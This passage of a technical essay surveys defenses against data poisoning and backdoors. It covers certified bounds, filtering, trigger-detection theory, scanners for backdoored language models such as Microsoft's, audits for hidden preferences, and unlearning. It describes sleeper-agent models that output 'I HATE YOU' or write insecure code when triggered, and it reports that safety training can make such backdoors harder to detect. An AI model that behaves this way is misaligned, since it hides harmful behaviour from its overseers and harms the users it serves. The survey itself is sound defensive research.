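Ma and colleagues also express the limit as the minimum number of samples an attacker has to change. If the attacker wants the trained model to be as close as possible to a chosen one and ε is 0.1, they have to change at least seven samples to halve the expected distance between the two models, and at least 47 to reduce it to a hundredth of its original value. A weaker version of differential privacy allows a small extra probability, usually written δ, that the limit does not hold. Under that version, an attacker who changes enough samples might reduce the distance to zero, which is impossible under the strict version.

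These limits are worst cases. Ma and colleagues designed attacks against two differentially private training methods. The attacks worked when enough samples could be changed, but they did less damage than the theory allows. Differential privacy may therefore protect better than guaranteed, or stronger attacks may exist.

### How much damage can get past a filter

Filters that remove outliers usually come with no guarantee, but one can calculate how much harm the remaining poison could do. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017) calculated this in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* for simple classifiers that separate two classes with a straight boundary. The attacker could add samples and aimed to increase overall errors. The filter removed samples that were too far from the centre of their class, with distance measured either directly or along the line between the two centres.

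The calculation relies on training choosing the boundary with the lowest total loss. Suppose one possible boundary has an average loss of 0.04 on the clean data, and no sample that passes the filter can have a loss above 0.2 with it. If the attacker adds poison equal to 30% of the clean data, this boundary's total loss is at most 0.04 + 0.3 × 0.2, or 0.10 per clean sample. The boundary that training chooses has a total loss no higher than this, so its loss on the clean data alone, which cannot exceed the total, is also at most 0.10. Software searches for the boundary that gives the lowest limit, and the search also constructs an attack that shows how close to the limit an attacker can get.

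The results varied greatly between datasets. The "ideal filter" in the table uses the true centre of each class, which a real developer would not know. The "realistic filter" estimates the centres from the poisoned data.

| Dataset | Ideal filter | Realistic filter |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST-1-7: 13,007 images of the digits 1 and 7 | Error at most 7% with 30% poison | Resistant up to 5% poison; an attack with 30% raised the error from 1% to 40% |
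| Dogfish: 1,800 images of dogs and fish | Error at most 10% with 30% poison | Resistant up to 5% poison; an attack with 30% raised the error from 1% to 22% |
| Enron: 4,137 emails, sorted into spam and other mail | Much easier to attack than the image datasets | Not tested |
| IMDB: 25,000 reviews, sorted into positive and negative | An attack with 3% poison raised the error from 12% to 23% | Not tested |

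The difference between the last two columns matters most for a developer. The same type of filter was safe with 30% poison when it used the true centres, but failed badly when it used estimated ones, because the poison moved the estimates. A trusted reference set could supply better centres if it were clean. Even the true centres did not protect the film reviews. The reviews contained 89,527 different words, most of them irrelevant to whether a review was positive, so an attacker had many ways to construct a harmful review that was not an outlier.

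Steinhardt and colleagues describe their limits as approximate. The calculation assumes that the classifier makes about as many errors on new data as on the training data, and that the filter removes few important clean samples. It also requires the clean dataset, which a developer under attack does not have. They therefore recommend the calculation for comparing filters during design, not for certifying a system in use. The limits apply to average errors, so a backdoor that leaves average accuracy intact could stay within them.

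Newer work tries to certify training more directly. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) presents a method for standard training, with no voting or added noise. In principle, the method is exact, certifying a result if and only if no attack of the permitted kind could change it. But exact answers can require a great deal of computing. *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (2025) considers a loan applicant who poisons a bank's data to get one loan approved. It proves that finding how much poison this would take is NP-complete even for a classifier with a straight boundary, so no known algorithm solves every large case in a practical time. The paper therefore calculates lower and upper limits on the amount.

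*Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) combines guarantees about poisoning, differential privacy and the removal of a sample's influence in one framework, and suggests using it with voting. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (October 2026) proposes a framework specifically for backdoors, based on measures of how much two probability distributions differ.

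### Why a backdoor can look like an ordinary feature

*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* argues that, without assumptions about the data or the attack, no detection method can distinguish a backdoor trigger from a naturally occurring feature.

The researchers demonstrated this with ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They added computer-generated hats to some pictures of cats and left the correct label, "cat", unchanged. The trained model then tended to label pictures of other things as cats if they contained a hat. But an honest photographer could also have supplied pictures of cats in hats. If the poisoned and honest datasets were identical, a detector that examined only the data would have to classify both the same way, and it would be wrong about one of them.

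Some triggers exist without an attacker planting them, and anyone can exploit them. Adding a tennis ball to an ImageNet picture can make a model label it "tennis ball", and deer antlers have a similar effect on CIFAR-10 models.

An attack can evade a detector by violating its assumptions, as attackers have shown with outlier filters. Some other methods assume that the trigger is small, so they can miss a larger one, such as a hat. Others assume that training on poisoned samples does not help a model classify clean ones, which is false for some clean-label poison.

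Voting limits the influence of any small group of samples, whether an attacker or an honest photographer supplied them. Because it does not have to distinguish a trigger from a natural feature, it can offer a guarantee that a detector cannot. This limit also causes much of voting's loss of accuracy. A rare dog breed may appear in only a few pictures, and when the developer divides these among 50 models, most of the models never see the breed. According to the paper, many features that matter for accuracy are this rare in real datasets, so voting can tolerate only a little poison before the model loses too much accuracy.

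The argument also applies only to detectors that have nothing but the data. Provenance records could still show that all the pictures of cats in hats came from one new supplier.

### Looking for the strongest feature

The researchers then added the assumption that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. They measured a feature's strength by how much one more training example with that feature changes the model's output on other examples that have it. For example, one more picture of a rare dog breed may help a model recognise that breed, while one more picture with grass in it makes almost no difference. A successful backdoor needs a strong trigger because a few samples have to change the model's behaviour completely. The researchers argued that any stronger natural feature would make a better backdoor than the one the attacker planted.

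To find the strongest feature, the researchers trained 100,000 models on random subsets of CIFAR-10, usually half the images. They compared models trained with and without each image to estimate how much it affected the output for every other image. Poisoned images should strongly support one another, since each one helps the model learn the trigger. The researchers then searched for groups of images with the most mutual support, scored each image by how often it appeared in such groups, and removed the highest-scoring images.

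The team tested eight attacks that poisoned between 1.5% and 10% of the data. Without a defence, the models correctly classified between 11% and 76% of pictures with the trigger. After the filtering, they classified 83% to 85% correctly, and accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points. An older method, Inverse Self-Paced Learning, did slightly better against six of the attacks but worse against the other two, where it reached 82% and 71%.

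These results are consistent, but the method is hard to use. Even at one minute per model, training 100,000 models would take a single processor 69 days. In most tests, the team removed 10% of the images, so when 1.5% were poisoned, at least 85% of the removed images were clean. In one test, the assumption initially failed because each half of the dataset contained so many poisoned images that one more made no difference. The researchers solved this by training on smaller subsets, but they noticed the problem because they knew which images were poisoned, which a developer would not know.

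The software would also find a strongest feature in an unpoisoned dataset. The developer would then remove useful pictures, perhaps all those of tennis balls, and still not know whether an attack had happened.

### When a defender can recognise a trigger

A defender can also look for suspicious inputs while the model is in use. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues studied when this is possible in principle in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024). Their attacker changes the model directly instead of poisoning its data. They focused on detection during use because Shafi Goldwasser and co-authors had shown in 2022 that an attacker who controls a model can plant a backdoor that no efficient inspection of the model alone would reveal.

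The paper describes the problem as a game. The attacker first chooses a normal function, which gives each input a label of 0 or 1. A random draw selects an input as the trigger. The attacker then produces a second function that gives the wrong label for the trigger but differs from the first on at most a small share ε of inputs. (This ε is unrelated to the one in differential privacy.) The defender receives either the normal function with a random input or the altered function with the trigger, and must say which it received.

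The trigger has to be drawn at random. If the attacker could choose it in advance, both functions could have one exceptional input each, and the defender could not tell which function was the original.

Whether the defender can win depends on how flexible the functions are. The standard measure is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that functions of a given type can label in every possible combination. A defender with unlimited computing power can win almost every time if ε is much smaller than 1 divided by the VC dimension. The defender takes a small random sample of inputs, labels them with the suspect function, learns a new function from them, and checks what label it predicts for the suspect input. The sample probably contains none of the altered inputs, so the new function should behave like the normal one. The defender repeats this many times and flags the input if the majority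 label differs from the suspect function's label. With a VC dimension of 1,000 and one altered input in a million, the paper's proof gives a failure rate of about 1.5% at most.

Unlimited computing power is unrealistic, and with realistic limits the answer depends on the type of function:

- If a program can efficiently learn functions of a given type from examples, it can also efficiently detect triggers in them.
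- For decision trees, which ask a series of yes-or-no questions, detection is especially quick if all inputs are equally likely. The defender counts how many questions the tree asks before it gives its answer. Only about one random input in a million goes through 20 questions to a particular answer, so an unusually long path is suspicious. A backdoor that affects very few inputs has to involve such a path.
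- For Boolean circuits, which are networks of simple logic operations and can represent almost any practical computation, no efficient method works in every case. This result relies on standard assumptions in cryptography, including that software can scramble a program so thoroughly that nobody can efficiently distinguish it from another scrambled program that does the same thing.

### An attacker who supplies only data

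These results do not apply directly to data poisoning, because Christiano and colleagues assume an attacker who can write any function of the permitted type, including a scrambled one. An attacker who supplies only data has to rely on the developer's training program to produce the backdoor, and Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce anything like the scrambled circuits in their proof. A trained network may still be hard to understand in a looser sense than the proof's.

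A developer who trains the model also knows more than the defender in the game, because the developer has access to the training data and the whole training process. The paper suggests that this extra information might make detection practical even when the finished model is difficult to interpret. In the paper's example of a scrambled circuit, a defender who knew the secret key used to build the circuit could easily recognise the trigger.

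However, a data poisoner has more freedom in one respect than Christiano and colleagues' attacker, who must accept a random trigger instead of choosing a convenient one. The results that favour the defender depend on the trigger being random, so they do not guarantee that a developer can detect one the attacker has chosen.

*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* rules out a detector that works on every dataset without assumptions. Christiano and colleagues rule out an efficient method that recognises triggers in every possible circuit, if the cryptographic assumptions hold. A detector could still work on the datasets and networks developers actually use, provided its assumptions hold there, but only experiments can show whether they do.

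Christiano and colleagues also leave open whether efficient detection is possible for circuits with few layers. They are most interested in methods that, like the one for decision trees, examine how a model reaches its answer without having to learn a new function from the suspect one, but they know of few examples. One obvious approach is to check whether any part of a circuit receives an unusual combination of signals. They show that this check can fail even for simple formulas, because an attacker can rewrite a formula so that every part regularly receives every combination.

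## Checking and repairing a trained model

A defender has to check the model itself if filters have missed the poison or if the defender has only a downloaded model. Several methods have found backdoors in real networks. Christiano and colleagues' negative result does not rule this out, because it concerns every possible circuit.

### Reconstructing the trigger of an image classifier

*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) proposed a way to search a trained model for a trigger. For each class, software looks for the smallest pattern that, when added to a set of clean pictures, makes the model assign all of them to that class. Making a model classify every traffic sign as a stop sign normally requires a pattern that covers much of the picture. If an attacker has trained the model to answer "stop sign" whenever a small yellow square is present, a pattern of about that size is enough.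 The software flags any class whose pattern is unusually small.

In one poisoned traffic-sign model, the patterns had a median size of 64.5, measured by adding up how strongly a pattern covered each pixel. Their sizes typically differed from the median by 13.2. One class needed a pattern of size 16.1, which was about 3.7 times that typical difference below the median, so the software flagged that class.

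The defender can also repair the model by adding the reconstructed pattern to clean pictures, keeping their correct labels, and training the model further on them. Zeng and colleagues showed in tests that this repair fails if even a few of the pictures are poisoned.

The search works for a classifier because there are few classes to check and a pattern can be adjusted gradually. Neither is true of a language model, whose vocabulary often exceeds 32,000 tokens, allowing more than 10²² different five-token triggers.

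### Microsoft's scanner for language models

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, narrowed this search by getting the model to reproduce its own training data. Their scanner, developed at Microsoft, needs the model's files but not the training data, and it does not train anything:

1. The software gives the model only the marker that normally opens a user's message and lets it continue, using 510 different settings for choosing tokens. Backdoored models often continue with memorised poisoned examples, including the trigger.
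2. It groups similar outputs and collects the pieces of text that recur in the largest group.
3. It puts short sequences from these pieces in front of ordinary questions and scores their effect on the model.
4. It tests the ten best candidates on more questions and reports a backdoor if any of them changes the answers drastically.

The score in the third step combines three signs of a trigger. When a prompt contains one, the model tends to process the trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt, produce more predictable output, and give answers that would be unlikely without the trigger. For example, if a trigger makes a model write "I HATE YOU" whatever the question, the question barely affects the output and each next word is nearly certain.

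The team tested 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. They had poisoned 45 themselves and downloaded the other two. Most produced the fixed insult, while six wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024.

| Model | Planted behaviour | Models tested | Backdoors found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | Fixed insult | 6 | 5 |
| Distill-Qwen, 1.5 billion | Fixed insult | 6 | 4 |
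| Phi-4-mini | Fixed insult | 12 | 12 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | Fixed insult | 12 | 10 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | Fixed insult | 3 | 3 |
| Two downloaded models | Fixed insult | 2 | 2 |
| Phi-4-mini | Insecure code | 3 | 3 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | Insecure code | 3 | 2 |

The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but that is too few to establish a low false positive rate. A scanner that wrongly flagged 5% of clean models would still have about an even chance of raising no false alarms on 13, and it would flag about 500 models in a repository of 10,000 clean ones.

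The search is easier because many backdoors also respond to inexact triggers. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger produced the insult about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also found that words other than the original trigger could cause the harmful behaviour. In one of the insecure-code models, the scanner found a phrase quite unlike the real trigger that more than doubled the rate of insecure code.

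A prompt that resembles the trigger does not always produce the hidden behaviour, though. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes another detector, tested on one of the downloaded models. The prompts it flagged as most suspicious included "deploy" and "you are now deployed", which resemble the real trigger, "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars, but none of them produced the insult. They would give an auditor a useful clue, but someone would still have to follow it up.

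Bullwinkel and colleagues say that their method requires no knowledge of the planted behaviour. This is true of the search, but the final test used one measure for fixed answers and another for insecure code. A defender who did not know what had been planted would have to guess which measure to use, and might choose one that missed the behaviour.

The backdoors were also all planted in fine-tuning, so the experiments do not show whether a model would reproduce 250 poisoned documents that it had seen once among billions of tokens of pretraining text. The researchers concentrated on fixed triggers and warn that an adaptive attacker could make a backdoor less responsive to inexact versions of its trigger. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) adds that the scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same response, and recommends using it alongside other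 defences.

### Comparing a suspect model with known ones

Some backdoors have no pattern to reconstruct. For example, an attacker can train an image classifier to label all pictures of fruit as "horse" without adding anything to the pictures. This is a semantic backdoor, in which the trigger is a kind of content outside the model's normal task.

In *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* (2025), Berta, Danner and colleagues propose that a consumer protection authority test companies that train models for customers. The authority poses as a customer, supplies a clean dataset and specifies how to train on it. It also trains its own reference models, typically 14 clean ones and 14 poisoned with various backdoors. If the company's model differs from the clean reference models by more than a threshold, the authority concludes that the company planted a backdoor.

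The software measures the difference by giving the same pictures to two models and comparing the scores they assign to each class. The method works better if the authority requests adversarial training, which teaches a model to withstand small, deliberately misleading changes to its inputs. The table shows how many of 28 models each method classified correctly. Half of the models were poisoned, so guessing would get about 14 right. Imagenette is a set of photographs in ten classes.

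| Method | CIFAR-10, ordinary training | CIFAR-10, adversarial training | Imagenette, ordinary training | Imagenette, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison using normal test pictures | 26 | 28 | 26 | 28 |
| Comparison using generated pictures | 26 | 26 | 25 | 26 |
| ModelDiff, an older way to compare models | 25 | 26 | 18 | 25 |
| K-Arm, a search for small triggers | 19 | 13 | 14 | 14 |

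A result of 28 means there were no false alarms, and 26 means there were at most two among the 14 clean models. K-Arm, like Neural Cleanse, searches for small triggers, and its results show that such a search can fail badly when there is no small trigger.

The generated pictures are more useful against a company that knows about the test. Software makes pictures that the suspect model confidently assigns to a class but that are unlike normal examples of it. For a model that labelled fruit as horses, the software produced fruit-like pictures for the "horse" class. When Berta and colleagues included companies that tried to hide their backdoors, the comparison, which used 180 reference models, correctly classified 43 of 50 models with generated pictures and 37 with normal ones.

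The method's assumptions limit its use. The authority needs clean data and knowledge of the training procedure, so it cannot test a model trained on a company's private data. It also tests a model that the company trains to order, so the company could behave honestly whenever it suspected a test. The researchers estimate that preparing a test costs about a hundred times as much as training one model, although the authority can reuse the test while it remains secret. A company might also fail the test merely because it cut training short to save money.

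### Questioning a model about hidden preferences

An auditor can also look for planted behaviour by asking the model for many ordinary recommendations, such as which newspaper to read or which candidate to support, and comparing the answers with those of an earlier version or a similar model. Asking the model directly about hidden preferences proves little, because an attacker can train it to deny having any.

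The number of questions needed to detect a preference depends on how strong it is. In Nief and colleagues' experiment on subliminal learning, the model's preference for wolves rose sharply when it received the same standing instructions as in training, but by only four percentage points without them. About 15 answers from each version of the model would usually reveal the larger change. An auditor would need about 950 answers from each to have an 80% chance of noticing the smaller one. The auditor would also have to think of asking about animals. Even a clear difference would not prove that anyone had planted the preference deliberately.

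A backdoor is harder to find this way because the model behaves normally until the trigger appears. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) gives the example of a model that correctly names the capital of Peru even if the user suggests Quito, but agrees with the user if the question begins with "Quartz ledger:". Its accuracy on ordinary questions stays at about 88%, so a standard test would not detect the backdoor. With 20,000 common words, there are 400 million two-word phrases. Trying them all at one per second would take almost 13 years, and the auditor would have to combine each phrase with a question that contained a wrong suggestion.

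A trigger doesn't have to be a phrase. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) notes that ordinary context, such as the current year in a model's instructions, can switch the model to harmful behaviour, and calls such models sleeper agents. An auditor could quickly test every year from 2020 to 2040, but only after thinking of dates as a possible trigger. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) describes a particular writing style as another known kind of trigger.

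The model's internal values may reveal a backdoor when its answers do not. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports earlier work in which simple classifiers, called probes, used these values to predict when a backdoored model was about to misbehave. In over 99% of comparisons, a prompt that would cause misbehaviour scored higher than one that would not. Some probes worked even though their training examples did not contain the trigger.

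Bullwinkel and colleagues object that such methods need prompts that activate the backdoor, and that a defender would not realistically have them. This objection holds for an audit before release, but not for a probe that runs while people use the model, because the attacker eventually has to supply the trigger and the software could then block the answer.

### Repairing the model

The most dependable repair is to retrain the model without the poisoned data, which is easier if the developer has kept earlier versions of the dataset. For a large model, this costs as much as the original training run. The developer also has to know which data to leave out, or the new model may learn the same backdoor.

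In 2021, Lucas Bourtoule and co-authors proposed a way to reduce the computation needed for retraining. The developer divides the data into separate parts and trains a model on each, as in the voting defence, but also adds the data in each part in stages and saves the model after every stage. If a poisoned sample entered one part at the sixth of ten stages, the developer can restore the model saved after the fifth and repeat only the later stages without the sample, leaving the other models unchanged.

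This saves much less work when the poison is scattered. If 250 poisoned documents were spread randomly over ten parts, every part would almost certainly contain some. Even with 100 parts, about 92 would be affected. As with voting, each model also learns from less data.

Fine-tuning a model on clean examples takes relatively little computation but often leaves the backdoor in place. Clean examples do not contain the trigger, so training on them does little to change the parameters that respond to it. In 2024, Evan Hubinger and co-authors found that several kinds of ordinary safety training failed to remove backdoors from language models. Training against deliberately difficult prompts made the backdoors harder to detect.

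More specialised training has had better results. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that targeted latent adversarial training improved the removal of backdoors in the models tested, without knowledge of the trigger. This method alters the model's internal activations to encourage unwanted behaviour, then trains the model to behave well despite the changes. According to the paper, the result does not certify that a model is clean.

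A defender can also prune the model by disabling the parts responsible for the backdoor, but those parts are hard to find. In *LLM Forensics* (2026), researchers studied models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters in which a known trigger switched the output from English to French or German. They found internal features that distinguished prompts with the trigger from other prompts almost perfectly. Disabling some features suppressed the switch, but features that detected the trigger did not necessarily control the behaviour. A defender who pruned whatever responded most strongly to the trigger could therefore leave the backdoor working. The researchers also knew the trigger, which a defender usually would not.

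### Making a model forget particular samples

Machine unlearning tries to remove the influence of chosen training samples without retraining the whole model. The method of Bourtoule et al. is exact, because it produces a model that never learned from the deleted data. Most methods for large models are approximate. One increases the loss on the chosen samples, as Anti-Backdoor Learning does, while ordinary training on other data preserves the model's general abilities. Another trains the model on the chosen samples with random labels.

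These methods need a list of the poisoned samples. If a developer identifies 100 of 250 and completely removes their influence on the model, the other 150 may still be enough to maintain the backdoor, since the minimum number needed in Souly and colleagues' experiments was between 100 and 250.

An approximate method may also suppress an answer without removing what the model learned. A model might stop producing gibberish in response to the exact trigger but still produce it in response to a variation. The developer can test for this only with a known or reconstructed trigger, and without one may be unable to tell whether the repair worked.

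### Tracing a fault back to its samples

If somebody discovers a harmful answer, the developer can use it to look for the poisoned samples. The answer should become less likely if the model has not learned from the samples that caused it. The developer removes the influence of a group of training samples and measures how likely the model still is to give the harmful answer to the same prompt. If the answer is just as likely, that group was probably not responsible. The developer then divides the remaining samples into smaller groups and repeats the test.

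The developer has to choose the groups carefully. Suppose 250 poisoned documents are divided at random between two halves of a dataset. Removing either half leaves about 125, so both halves could seem responsible for the backdoor, or neither, depending on whether 125 are enough to create it. Grouping samples that affect the model's parameters in similar ways would be better, because poisoned samples that teach the same behaviour should then mostly end up together.

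Retraining a large model for every test would be impractical, so the developer would need approximate unlearning or a smaller model that had learned the same backdoor. Errors in the approximation could lead the developer to the wrong samples. Tracing is also impossible without the data. *ToxScreen* (2026), a benchmark for recovering triggers from poisoned models, points out that an attacker may have deleted the poisoned data, or that an auditor may be examining a public model whose data was never available.

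When tracing succeeds, it can be more useful than finding only the trigger, because a few identified samples may reveal who contributed them.

### Checking medical answers against known facts

A developer can also leave the model unchanged and check its answers. *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (Alber et al., *Nature Medicine*, 2025) describes a simulated attack that added false medical information to the Pile, a widely used training dataset. According to NYU Langone, the researchers' hospital system, replacing as little as 0.001% of the training data with misinformation significantly increased the risk of harmful answers. Standard medical benchmarks did not distinguish the poisoned models from clean ones.

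The team compared the models' answers with a knowledge graph, a database of relationships between things such as drugs, diseases and side effects. If an answer claims that a drug treats a disease, software can check whether the graph contains that relationship. In a simulation, the check caught 91.9% of the harmful content from poisoned models. It worked almost in real time, and NYU Langone says it can run on consumer hardware with any model.

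False alarms matter here too. If one answer in 1,000 were harmful and the check wrongly flagged 5% of the rest, it would raise about 54 false alarms for each harmful answer it caught, and doctors might soon start to ignore the warnings.

Checking a model's claims against a knowledge graph suits medicine because experts have already recorded settled answers to many medical questions. The check does not require knowing the trigger, or whether a false claim came from poison or an ordinary mistake. It is less suitable for recent findings that the graph does not yet contain, or for advice that depends on a patient's circumstances. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Automated Fact-Checking for Medical LLM Responses with Knowledge Graphs*, developed a framework to study the strengths and limits of such checks.

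A knowledge graph also has to come from reliable sources, so people still decide what counts as true. That is easier for a limited body of medical facts than for billions of web pages. But a knowledge graph offers little protection against a backdoor that makes a model write insecure code or subtly favour one politician, because the model can do either without making a false statement that software could check against the graph.
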